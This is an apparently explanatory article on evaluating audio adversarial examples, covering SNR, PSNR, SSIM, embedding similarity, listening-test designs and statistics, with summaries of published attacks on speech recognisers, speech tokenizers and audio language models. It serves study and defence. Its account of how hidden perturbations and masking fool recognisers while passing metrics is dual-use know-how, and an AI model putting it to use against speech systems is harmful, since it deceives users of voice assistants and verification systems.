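# Measuring whether audio adversarial examples stay inaudible and keep their words: PSNR, SSIM and text-embedding similarity

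## What an audio adversarial example is and what has to be measured

An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine gives a wrong or chosen output but people notice nothing. The original recording is called the clean clip, and the change added to it is called the perturbation. Security researchers make these recordings to find out how far they can trust software that processes audio, such as dictation programs and voice assistants. Anyone can check the machine's output, but finding out whether people would notice the change takes listeners, so researchers often report a number instead. One such number is peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the size of the perturbation in decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing, compares two pictures or two signals patch by patch. Text-embedding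 similarity compares the meaning of two transcripts, using the vectors that a language model assigns to them.

### Sound as numbers

Sound is a change of air pressure over time. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, and a computer measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample, and its value is the amplitude. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, give 16,000 samples per second as a common rate for microphone speech, with each sample a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Machine-learning software often divides these integers by 32,768 so that every sample lies between −1 and 1. Comparing figures across papers requires knowing which scale the researchers used, because a change of 33 units on the integer scale is a change of about 0.001 on the other.

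At 16,000 samples per second, a three-second clip is a list of 48,000 numbers. Their average doesn't measure how strong the sound is, because positive and negative values cancel. The usual measure is the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average of the squared samples.

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N)

A signal's power is the square of its RMS. The ratio of two powers in decibels is 10·log₁₀(P₁/P₂), which equals 20·log₁₀ of the ratio of the two RMS values. If the clip has an RMS of 0.1 and the perturbation has an RMS of 0.001, the clip has 100 times the amplitude and 10,000 times the power, so it is 40 dB above the perturbation.

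A decibel figure always needs a reference. For sound in air, the reference is roughly the faintest pressure a person can hear. An audio file has no such reference, because the pressure that reaches the ear depends on the volume setting. A perturbation 40 dB below the speech might be inaudible on a phone in a busy street but audible through headphones in a quiet room.

A list of samples shows when a sound is loud, but it is hard to tell from it which pitches the sound contains. To find them, a program cuts the clip into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and computes how much energy each window has at each frequency. A spectrogram shows the results as a picture, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and darker areas marking more energy. A mel spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as the ear does.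 Jurafsky and Martin give the conversion from hertz (f) to mels (m) as m = 1127·ln(1 + f/700). The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138. With 80 frequency bands, a common choice, the three-second clip becomes a picture of 80 rows and about 300 columns. Programs usually also take the logarithm of each value, because people are less sensitive to a small difference between loud sounds than between soft ones.

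A speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, often starts from the spectrogram. In OpenAI's Whisper, an example used in *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), one part of the network, the encoder, converts the spectrogram into a sequence of internal vectors, and another part, the decoder, produces the transcript from them piece by piece. An audio language model also takes sound as input, but it answers in text or speech, so its output may be a reply to a question rather than a transcript. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) explains that many such models start with a speech tokenizer, which turns the sound into a sequence of codes. The language model then handles these codes much as it handles pieces of text.

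### From clean clip to adversarial example

The altered recording is x' = x + δ, where x is the clean clip and δ is the perturbation, added sample by sample. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) require that the model's output for x' differ from the correct one and that the size of δ stay below a chosen bound ε. Size can mean the largest change to any one sample, ‖δ‖∞, or the length of the whole perturbation as a vector, ‖δ‖₂, which is its RMS times the square root of the number of samples. Lan and colleagues also require, in words, that the recording seem normal to people, but their formula uses the bound ε in place of a listener's judgment.

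Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, were the first to make a recogniser transcribe existing audio as any full sentence they chose. The best earlier attack of this kind had managed only phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech, with complete access to the model. They fed it the audio files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker in a room. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of read speech, and picked ten wrong transcripts for each. DeepSpeech produced the chosen text exactly, every time.

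The mean perturbation was −31 dB, measured by comparing the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the clip. Carlini and Wagner likened this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, so some clips carried a much louder perturbation than the mean. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that people would not hear a small enough perturbation, but they conceded that their measure might not be perfect and invited readers to play the files.

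Since then, researchers have attacked a wider range of systems. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) made speech enhancers, which remove background noise, output a different sentence. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) altered only the sound to change the answers of language models that take in both sound and video. Zhang and colleagues attacked the speech tokenizer, and the damage carried over to downstream recognisers and audio language models.

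### Three claims that papers run together

An audio adversarial example succeeds if listeners notice no change, the words they hear stay the same, and the machine's output changes. If listeners cannot tell the altered recording from the clean clip, they must also hear the same words. But they can hear the same words and still notice a change, such as a faint hiss under a sentence. What listeners hear does not show whether the machine's output has changed.

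Some researchers test separately whether listeners hear the same words and whether the altered audio sounds clean. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners transcribed original and altered clips and made nearly the same number of errors on both. This is direct evidence that the words survived but little evidence that the clips sounded clean, so the researchers tested sound quality separately. A clip can keep its words and still sound noisy. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), 83% of listeners heard noise in altered clips designed to withstand playback in a room, compared with 6% for clean clips, even though the researchers had shaped the perturbation to hide beneath the speech.

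Measuring an attack's effect on the machine requires a baseline, because recognisers also make mistakes on clean clips. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) report an average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words per word of the reference transcript) of 16.4% on clean clips and 92.6% on altered ones, and only the increase is due to the attack. Hussain and colleagues instead count only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack.

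Papers differ even on whether a high word error rate means success. In *Dompteur* (2021), the reference transcript is the sentence the attacker wanted, so a rate of 0% means complete success. Zhang and colleagues want the transcript to go wrong in any way, so for them a high rate is the success. They also read a high rate as damage to the semantic content of the speech, but the rate comes from the target model's transcript, and a person playing the same clip may follow every word. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) similarly treats a larger signal-to-noise ratio (the power of the clean clip over that of the perturbation, in decibels) as a smaller likelihood that a person notices the perturbation. That may well be true for one kind of noise at several volumes, but it is a much less safe assumption when comparing two perturbations of different shape.

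Makarov and colleagues avoid the confusion by reporting "attack success" and "perturbation impact" as separate groups of metrics. PSNR, SSIM and text-embedding similarity can be divided into the same two groups.

| Measure | Listeners notice nothing | The words people hear are unchanged | The machine's output has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Indirectly, through the size of the perturbation | No | No |
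| SSIM | Indirectly, through the likeness of two spectrograms or waveforms | No | No |
| Text-embedding similarity | No | Yes, if listeners wrote the transcripts; indirectly, if a separate recogniser stands in for them | Yes, if one text is the attacked model's output |

Text-embedding similarity can measure either whether listeners still hear the same words or whether the attacked model's output has changed, depending on which texts are compared. An attacker wants high similarity between listeners' transcripts of the original and altered audio, but low similarity between the model's outputs for the two. If a paper reports a similarity of 0.9 without saying where the two texts came from, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

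### Limit, filter or result

The strength of a metric as evidence also depends on when the researchers used it. They can set a limit on it while they make the perturbation, use it to filter finished clips, or compute it at the end as a result.

Nafez and colleagues want perturbations to be "nearly imperceptible", which they take to mean a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. To enforce this, they let no sample change by more than √(P/10^2.7), where P is the power of the clean clip. For a clip with an RMS of 0.1, that cap is about 0.0045. The cap keeps the average squared change at or below P/501, so the ratio cannot fall below 27 dB. Every clip passes however it sounds, so reporting 27 dB or better for these clips would only restate the limit.

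Makarov and colleagues capped the energy of the perturbation and then reported the signal-to-noise ratio, which mostly reflects the cap. For one type of enhancer, with their other setting held fixed, lowering the cap from 10 to 6 to 3 raised the mean ratio from 12.9 to 21.2 to 32.5 dB. Their measure of attack success is more informative. The word error rate between the enhancer's output and the attacker's sentence rose from 0.20 to 0.45 to 1.17 (extra words can push it above 1), so the attack had failed at the lowest cap.

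Filters select from finished clips. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the similarity between sentence embeddings to decide whether an output counts as a success. To set the thresholds, the researchers had ChatGPT-4 reword each target sentence six times and measured how close the rewordings came to the original. This is a sensible way to choose a cut-off, but if a filter removes everything below 0.8, for example, the average of what remains must be at least 0.8, so the share that failed is more useful. Listening tests can also have filters. The transcription test in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* included only altered clips that had taken at most 500 optimisation steps, so its good result may not hold for harder ones.

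Besides the arithmetic, there is another reason to distrust a measure that served as a limit. The program that makes the perturbation searches a huge number of possible changes for one that fools the machine. The limit rules out changes that score badly, but the search can still use any that score well, including loud or ugly ones that the measure fails to penalize. Any agreement between the measure and human hearing was found on ordinary noise and distortion, and nothing keeps the search near those.

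de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, demonstrated the effect in speech enhancement. They trained a network to raise PESQ, a score that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech. It reached 3.82, against 1.97 for the untreated noisy recordings, which would have passed for state of the art. Ten audio experts then rated its output the worst of everything they heard, below the noisy recordings themselves, probably because of high-pitched artefacts. The score had an even cruder hole. Replacing the first sample of each noisy file with one very large value, and touching nothing else, brought the average to 3.46.

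The result shows that a good score loses much of its value as evidence once a system has been optimised for it, and de Oliveira and colleagues recommend checking with other measures and a listening test. It does not show that perturbations made under a signal-to-noise limit sound bad, because those only have to meet the limit, whereas the network was trained to push the score as high as possible.

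Nafez and colleagues followed the first half of that advice. They scored about four hours of their 27 dB clips with PESQ and with STOI, which rates intelligibility from 0 to 1. They had used neither metric to make the perturbations. The STOI score was 0.97, which suggests that the words were intact. The PESQ score was 3.0 on a scale that ends at about 4.5, and the researchers traced the loss to a steady low hiss that listeners might faintly hear in the pauses between words.

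## What "imperceptible" means and how listeners are tested

Papers use "imperceptible" for at least four standards. Some researchers mean that nobody could tell the recording from the original, while others mean only that people can still use it comfortably. A recording with a faint hiss in the pauses between words might meet the second standard but not the first. A listening test that shows a recording meets one standard may be little evidence that it meets the others.

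### Four standards under one name

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yao Qin and colleagues define "imperceptible" to mean that listeners cannot distinguish the altered recording from the clean clip. This is the strictest standard. Listeners have both recordings to compare, so they can identify the altered one by a hiss too faint to notice on its own.

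Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that nobody can fully verify that a change to audio is imperceptible. A complete test would have to cover listeners with different training and hearing, as well as different equipment, volume settings and background noise. When they played altered clips to themselves on fixed equipment, the volume and their concentration still affected what they could hear. A test can show at most that certain listeners, under certain conditions, could not tell the original and altered recordings apart.

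Under a looser standard, an altered recording passes if listeners who hear it alone notice no noise. Qin and colleagues consider this test the closest to a real attack, because a victim would rarely have the clean clip to compare. People also report noise in clean clips, so the rate for altered clips is meaningful only when compared with the rate for clean ones.

Plausibility is usually an even looser standard. Travers and colleagues studied systems that identify speakers by voice, which some banks use to verify customers. They call a recording plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs for that use believe it could have arrived by a natural route, such as a noisy phone line. A bank employee checking a suspicious call has no clean version to compare it with and expects some line noise, so the attacker only has to avoid sounding odd. Making the perturbation inaudible helps the attacker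 only if it also makes the attack harder to detect.

The researchers tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 119 people who passed the attention checks heard six labelled examples and then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. When no sample had changed by more than 0.001, listeners rated two kinds of altered clip normal almost as often as genuine clean recordings, within 4.75 percentage points. They rated the altered clips normal more often than randomly chosen genuine recordings, by over 13 points, but that comparison favours the altered clips because the researchers had avoided noisy recordings when choosing what to alter. With a limit 100 times larger, listeners rated 62% of the clips from the researchers' own method abnormal, against 30% of the random genuine ones. The argument that plausibility is enough seems sound, but an attacker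 still has to limit how loud the perturbation is.

A recording can also be free of noise and still be implausible. One attack hides a command in a song, and listeners in the same study rated 93.7% of its clips as abnormal, since a song is out of place when a customer is supposed to be speaking.

The loosest standard is that the perturbation does not interfere with normal use. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked speech tokenizers, say they aim for this rather than true imperceptibility. They compare their noise to the background noise of a café or a street, where people routinely follow speech. Twenty volunteers compared altered versions of four English sentences with the originals and rated them from 0 to 5. The average ratings were 3.01 for sound quality, 4.32 for how closely the words matched and 3.87 for how closely the voice matched.

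Zhang and colleagues count a quality score above 3 as acceptable, citing earlier research. The 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so the true average could easily be below 3. The threshold is also uncertain, because 3 is the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 but not of one from 0 to 5, and a threshold set on one scale does not automatically apply to the other. Even an average reliably above 3 would only suggest that listeners can tolerate the noise, which they may still hear throughout the recording.

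### What each kind of test can show

In an ABX test, the listener hears two clips, A and B, one clean and one altered. A third clip, X, is a copy of one of them, picked at random, and the listener says which. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time. If a computer picks X, the person running the test cannot reveal the answer. The listener doesn't need to know what the perturbation sounds like or which clip is the original, because any audible difference is enough for them to match X.

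In a two-alternative forced choice test, the listener hears two clips and answers a question such as "Which is the original?", even when unsure. Guessing gives 50% on average, but to do better the listener must both hear a difference and know which clip is clean. If the perturbation makes speech sound slightly crisper, listeners might keep choosing the altered clip as the original and score well below 50%. Such a low score is evidence that they heard the perturbation, though a reader could mistake it for evidence that the perturbation was inaudible.

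Researchers can also ask listeners whether two clips are identical. Some listeners answer "different" more readily than others when unsure, so the test needs some identical pairs. The false-alarm rate is the share of these pairs that listeners call different.

In rating tests, listeners judge how good a clip sounds. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets out procedures for speech in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996). In the simplest, the listener hears one clip and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average over listeners is called the mean opinion score. In another, the listener hears the clean clip first, as a reference, and rates how much worse the second one sounds. FORCE Technology, a company that runs listening tests, describes this method as highly sensitive and suited to systems of good quality.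 Ratings without a reference are better evidence of how a clip sounds in normal use, because people normally hear recordings without one.

MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") lets a listener compare many versions of a clip at once. The listener can switch freely between the labelled clean clip and several unlabelled versions, which include the altered ones, a hidden copy of the clean clip and at least one deliberately degraded version, called an anchor. The listener rates each unlabelled version from 0 to 100. Someone who rates the hidden clean copy poorly is either not hearing the differences or not paying attention. The anchors stop listeners from using the whole scale for trivial differences.

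ITU (2015) recommends MUSHRA for assessing intermediate audio quality, and FORCE Technology's *ITU-R BS.1534-3* describes the same use. MUSHRA would work well for ranking several noisy attacks, but poorly for showing that one very quiet perturbation is inaudible. The altered clip and the hidden clean copy would both score near the top, and the spread of the ratings could hide a small real difference.

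ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) is a standard meant for changes that people cannot detect without strictly controlled conditions and proper statistics. Listeners hear the clean clip and then two more, one clean and one altered, in random order. They identify the hidden clean clip and grade the other on a scale from 5 (imperceptible) through 4 (perceptible but not annoying) down to 1 (very annoying). Combining a forced choice with a rating can show both whether people hear the perturbation and how much it bothers them.

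| Test | Result if listeners hear no perturbation | Standard it can test |
|---|---|---|
| ABX | About 50% correct | Indistinguishable from the clean clip |
| Forced choice of the original | About 50% correct | Indistinguishable from the clean clip |
| "Are these identical?" | As many "different" answers as for identical pairs | Indistinguishable from the clean clip |
| "Do you hear any noise?" | As many "yes" answers as for clean clips | No noise noticed |
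| Normal, abnormal or unsure | As many "abnormal" answers as for clean clips | Plausible as an ordinary recording |
| MUSHRA | Same rating as the hidden clean copy | Harmless to normal use; weak evidence on small differences |
| Five-point rating of one clip | Same average as clean clips | Harmless to normal use |

### How many trials a claim of inaudibility needs

A listener who guesses on all 20 trials of an ABX test has a 2.1% chance of getting 15 or more right, because this happens in 21,700 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. The chance of getting 14 or more right is 5.8%. At the usual 5% significance level, the listener therefore needs at least 15 correct answers before a researcher can conclude that they heard a difference.

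Now suppose the perturbation really is audible, though only just, and the listener is right 60% of the time in the long run. The chance of at least 15 correct answers in 20 is then

P(at least 15) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20,

which comes to about 13%. In the other 87% of such tests, the researcher would find "no significant difference" for a perturbation that the listener can sometimes hear. A null result from 20 trials is very weak evidence that a clip is inaudible.

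A success rate of 60% is only 10 percentage points above guessing, but in a simple model it means that the listener heard the difference in one trial out of five. The model assumes that the listener hears the difference in a fraction h of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half the guesses are right, so the overall success rate is h + (1 − h)/2, or (1 + h)/2, which is 60% when h is 0.2.

More trials make a real ability to hear the perturbation much easier to detect. With 160 trials, a listener needs 91 correct for significance, and one who is right 60% of the time reaches that in about 81% of tests. But pooling trials from several people can hide a listener who hears the perturbation. Suppose ten people do 16 trials each, and one hears it every time while the other nine never hear it and have to guess. Their combined success rate is expected to be 55%, and the pooled test reaches significance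 only about a third of the time. Yet the one listener who hears it scores 16 out of 16, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening by guessing. Researchers who want to claim that nobody can hear a perturbation should therefore check each listener's results as well as the total.

Averaging over clips can hide the same problem, because an attack may leave a much louder perturbation on some clips than on others. The average can be good even if listeners can easily pick out the worst clips.

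Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption. The researcher chooses the largest effect they would still call negligible, say a success rate of 60%. The test assumes that listeners do at least that well, and the researcher may claim inaudibility only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Too little data therefore makes inaudibility harder to claim, not easier as in an ordinary test.

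With 20 trials, the researcher could rule out a 60% rate of correct answers only if the listener got 7 or fewer right. Someone who hears no difference would average 10 and would score that low only 13% of the time. So 20 trials are nearly useless for showing whether a slight perturbation is audible. With 160 trials, the listener must get 85 or fewer right, which someone who is guessing does about 81% of the time. A stricter limit of 55%, which in the simple model means hearing the difference in one trial out of ten, takes more than 600 trials for a similar chance of ruling it out.

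### Three listening studies

None of the three studies below used an ABX test or an equivalence test. Together they do cover most of the other questions.

Qin and colleagues shaped their perturbations to stay under the masking threshold, the level below which louder speech at nearby frequencies should hide them. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, asked them to wear headphones and gave each person 20 tasks of one kind, with clips they could replay. The researchers included questions with obvious answers and excluded three people who got them wrong.

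For examples meant to go straight into the recogniser as a file, without surviving playback in a room, the results were these:

| Question | Clean clips | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the clean clip as the original or more natural one | 50% expected by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Called the pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

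The masked examples come close to the standard that listeners notice no noise. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero. If about 26 people answered 20 questions each, divided evenly among the three kinds of clip, each kind received roughly 170 answers. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about 5 points fewer reports of noise to 13 points more.

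The same examples fail the stricter standard required by the paper's own definition. When listeners could compare the two recordings, they picked the clean one 66% of the time. Qin and colleagues describe this as only 16% better than guessing. But if listeners guessed at random whenever they didn't hear the difference, they heard it in about a third of the pairs.

The masked examples look better when listeners are asked whether two clips are identical than when they face a forced choice. Listeners called 85% of truly identical pairs identical and 76% of the masked ones. Under the same kind of model, this implies that they heard a real difference in only about 11% of the masked pairs. The most likely reason for the gap is that people who are unsure tend to answer "identical", while a forced choice makes them act on a faint impression. A paper that asked only whether clips were identical could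 report a much better result for the same audio.

The added noise was far easier to hear in examples built to keep working after playback in a simulated room. 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for clean clips, 89% picked out the original, and 71% said the two recordings differed. Masking still helped, since without it every listener heard noise in such examples and 97% picked out the original.

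Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, used a more detailed masking model but got worse results from listeners. They surveyed 25 colleagues and friends, who listened in a web browser on a phone or computer of their choice. Listeners rated 82% of the original clips clean but only 36% of the masked ones. They called 90% of the pairs of original clips identical, compared with 44% of the pairs that included a masked clip, and they picked out the original 80% of the time.

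Each of these figures rests on about 50 answers, two from each person, so the 36% could plausibly be anything from the mid-20s to about 50%. The gap from 82% is still too large to be chance. The masked clips probably sounded worse. These listeners don't seem to have been more suspicious in general, because they found fault with 18% of the clean clips, almost the same as the 19% in the 2019 study. The two teams attacked different recognisers and generated their perturbations differently, so using a masking model does not guarantee a particular result with listeners.

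Masking improved on an unmasked attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, for which listeners rated only 14% of clips clean. Listeners preferred the masked clips even though their perturbations were about 16 dB stronger relative to the speech. But they picked out the original 80% of the time with both attacks. Masking therefore seems to have made the audio more pleasant without making the original harder to identify, though this is based on only 50 answers.

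The survey also had a transcription task. Each person transcribed one version of a clip, clean or altered, and noted any other words in the background. Everyone transcribed the speech correctly. Three people noticed extra words, and one of them correctly heard "please", part of the attacker's chosen sentence, in an unmasked clip. The 25 people were split across five versions, so only about five people heard each one. Five correct transcriptions out of five are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%, so the task rules out little more than gross damage to the words.

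In the third study, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma hid short phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They tested six altered clips with 25 people each, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person listened three times and learned a little more before each new question.

After the first listen, between 32% and 56% of people, depending on the clip, reported hearing something abnormal, such as fuzzy music, birds in the background or a bad Skype connection. The researchers then revealed that the clip contained a voice and asked for any words, and nobody wrote down the hidden phrase. Finally, they asked people to pick the phrase from a list of eight. Between 0% and 8% chose the right one, and most said they weren't sure.

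Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their examples are almost unnoticeable. They have good evidence that listeners can't identify the hidden phrase. Across all six clips, 46 of the 150 answers named a phrase, and 6 of those 46 (13%) were right, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing among eight phrases. The evidence that listeners don't notice the noise is much weaker, since at least 32% of listeners noticed something in each clip, and more than half did in the worst one. The study also gives no figure for the untouched music, so we can't tell how many people would have called that abnormal too. The comments about a bad connection fit plausibility better than imperceptibility, because these listeners heard that the sound was off and found an innocent explanation.

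### Headphones, replay and prior warning

Headphones keep out room noise that might cover a faint hiss, so a test that requires them is harder for an attack to pass. Qin and colleagues asked listeners to wear headphones but could not check over the internet that they did. In the survey by Ettenhofer and colleagues, 16 of the 25 people (64%) used headphones and 9 used loudspeakers. This mix is closer to how people listen in daily life, but the groups are too small for a useful comparison. The survey's audio player also showed a small waveform of each sound, which may have given some listeners a visual clue.

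Travers and colleagues think that claims of imperceptibility should be tested in a soundproof room with controlled headphones, and that an online test is good enough for plausibility. This seems right. A bank employee will hear a call on ordinary equipment, so a plausibility test should include variation in equipment. When the test is whether listeners can tell two recordings apart, that variation can hide a difference that better equipment would reveal.

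Replaying a clip gives the listener more chances to notice a change. If someone had a 10% chance of catching a faint click on each play, and the plays were independent, five plays would raise the chance to 41%. Real plays are not independent, because a person who misses a sound once may keep missing it, but extra plays still improve the odds. Practice helps too, and in the 2019 study people were about 3% better at telling altered from clean clips in the second half of their session.

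Warning listeners about an attack tells them what to listen for. Ettenhofer and colleagues put the questions that might teach people what an attack sounds like late in their survey, and Yakura and Sakuma asked about abnormal sounds before mentioning a voice. Travers and colleagues instead trained their listeners first, because they wanted to imitate staff who know about such attacks. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a result from unwarned listeners is weak evidence of whether an investigator would notice an attack.

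The other clips in a session can also affect how listeners judge a clip. In the first experiment by Qin and colleagues, 19% of people heard noise in clean clips, compared with 6% in the experiment with the noisier, room-robust examples. They believe that hearing obvious distortion made the clean clips easier to recognise as clean. The same contrast could make listeners less likely to report a faint hiss in an altered clip, so testing a quiet attack alongside much louder ones may make it seem less audible than it is.

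## PSNR and signal-to-noise ratio: measuring the energy of the change

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) both measure the energy of the perturbation, which is the sum of its squared samples. Computing them takes only a few lines of code and no listeners. But two perturbations with the same energy can sound very different, because energy does not depend on which frequencies a sound contains or when it occurs. Researchers also compare the energy with different reference values, so the same audio can score 20 dB in one paper and 52 dB in another.

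### Five measures of one clip

For example, a three-second speech clip has an RMS of 0.05 and a largest sample of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. The perturbation is random noise uniformly distributed between −0.00866 and 0.00866, so its RMS is 0.00866/√3 = 0.005.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the altered recording and the clean clip.

MSE = ((x'₁ − x₁)² + (x'₂ − x₂)² + … + (x'_N − x_N)²) / N

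Since x' − x is the perturbation δ, the MSE is the square of δ's RMS, which is 0.000025 in this example. The same noise has an MSE of about 26,800 on the 16-bit integer scale, but a ratio of signal to noise is the same on either scale.

SNR compares the perturbation with the clean clip.

SNR = 10·log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ²) = 20·log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ))

The speech has ten times the RMS of the noise, so the SNR is 20 dB. Recent papers on attacks against speech recognisers often report SNR, including *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026).

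PSNR replaces the RMS of the clean clip with a chosen peak value.

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(peak² / MSE) = 20·log₁₀(peak / RMS(δ))

The formula is standard in image processing. Martini (2024), in *Measuring objective image and video quality*, gives the peak as 2ᵇ − 1 for pixels of b bits, which is 255 for an ordinary 8-bit greyscale picture. Pixel values start at 0, so 255 is both the largest value and the width of the range. Audio samples run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible value is 1 but the range is 2 wide. A researcher might also use the largest sample in the clip, 0.5, as the peak. The PSNR of the example is 40 dB with a peak of 0.5, 46 dB with 1 and 52 dB with 2. A program that kept the image setting of 255 by mistake would report 94 dB.

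Scale-invariant SNR (SI-SNR) ignores differences in volume. The program subtracts the mean from each recording, scales the clean clip by the factor a that best fits it to the altered one, and counts the remaining difference as noise.

a = Σx'ᵢxᵢ / Σxᵢ²

SI-SNR = 10·log₁₀(Σ(a·xᵢ)² / Σ(x'ᵢ − a·xᵢ)²)

Random noise has almost no correlation with the speech, so a is very close to 1 and the SI-SNR is also about 20 dB.

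The decibel measure of Carlini and Wagner uses the largest samples instead of RMS values.

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|)

This gives about −35 dB for the example. A lower number means a quieter perturbation, whereas for the other three ratios a higher number does.

There is no fixed conversion between this peak-based measure and SNR, because the conversion depends on the signal's crest factor C, which is how far its largest sample is above its RMS, in decibels.

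dBₓ(δ) = −SNR + C(δ) − C(x)

The speech has a crest factor of 20 dB and the noise has one of 4.8 dB, so the result is −20 + 4.8 − 20, or about −35 dB. A perturbation made of short spikes with the same crest factor as the speech would score −20 dB at the same SNR.

### Why speech scores so high on PSNR

Subtracting the formula for SNR from the one for PSNR removes the perturbation altogether.

PSNR = SNR + 20·log₁₀(peak / RMS(x))

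The extra term depends only on the clean clip and the chosen peak. In the example, it adds 20, 26 or 32 dB. Speech has a low RMS relative to its peak because a few loud vowels set the peak, while much of the clip is softer sounds and pauses.

The extra term is much smaller for pictures. Martini reports that Baboon, a standard test image, has a mean brightness of about 146 and a variance of roughly 2,300. Its RMS is therefore √(146² + 2,300), or about 154, and the extra term is 4.4 dB. The same calculation gives 6.6 dB for Peppers, another test image. At a PSNR of 40 dB, these two images have an SNR of roughly 33 to 36 dB. At the same PSNR, the example clip, with a peak of 1, would have an SNR of 14 dB, so the noise would have a fifth of the speech's amplitude.

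If the peak is fixed at 1, the clean clip has no effect on the PSNR. The noise in the example gives a PSNR of 46 dB when added to normal speech. It would give the same PSNR when added to a whisper with an RMS of 0.005, even though the noise would then be as strong as the whisper and the SNR would fall from 20 dB to 0 dB.

Recording level matters for the same reason. Halving the volume of both the speech and the noise raises the PSNR by 6 dB and leaves the SNR at 20 dB. A listener who turns the volume back up hears the same thing as before, so the higher PSNR doesn't reflect an improvement. Quiet recordings can therefore get higher PSNRs than loud ones under the same attack.

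### Noise in the pauses

Noise can be audible in quiet passages even when the SNR is high, because SNR adds up the energy of the whole clip before taking the ratio. Suppose the clip has a pause with only faint background sound, at an RMS of 0.001. The noise there still has an RMS of 0.005, so the local SNR is −14 dB. The overall SNR remains 20 dB because nearly all the clip's energy is in the speech, but a listener may well hear hiss in the pause, where no louder sound covers it.

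Segmental SNR makes this easier to see. The program computes the SNR of each short frame and averages the results.

Segmental SNR = (SNR₁ + SNR₂ + … + SNR_M) / M

If pauses take up a fifth of the example and the speech is equally loud throughout, the speech frames score 21 dB and the pause frames −14 dB, so the average over all frames is 14 dB. This average is a useful warning, but the lowest frames are more informative because a listener needs only one audible stretch to notice the change.

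The same problem arises when a perturbation covers only part of a recording. Xie and colleagues altered a three-second window of each utterance and required an SNR of 20 dB within that window. Measured over a whole 15-second utterance of steady loudness, the same noise would have scored 27 dB, because the total speech energy would be five times greater while the noise energy stayed the same. Measuring only within the window is stricter and makes the number easier to interpret.

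The attack by Xie and colleagues is meant for live speech, though, so the attacker cannot measure the energy of words not yet spoken. Their experiments used the exact energy of the window, but they also checked how much the SNR would shift if they estimated that energy from the preceding three seconds. The median shift was 1.3 dB, and a tenth of cases shifted by more than 3.4 dB. In practice, a nominal 20 dB could fairly often be 17 or 23 dB.

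A limit on each sample can protect the pauses. At each step of their search, Fang and colleagues limit the change to each sample to a fixed fraction of that sample's amplitude, which allows large changes in loud passages and only small ones in quiet passages. If that fraction were a tenth, every stretch of the recording, including the pauses, would have an SNR of at least 20 dB. This solves the problem of averaging, but it doesn't show whether people can hear noise at 20 dB.

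### Changes that the scores misjudge

The table lists several changes to the example clip. The echo row excludes the part of the echo that runs past the end of the clip, and the delay is long enough that the two waveforms are uncorrelated.

| Change | SNR | PSNR, peak 1 | Peak-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, as above | 20 dB | 46 dB | −35 dB |
| Same noise, followed by three seconds of untouched silence | 20 dB | 49 dB | −35 dB |
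| Same noise, with speech and noise both at half volume | 20 dB | 52 dB | −35 dB |
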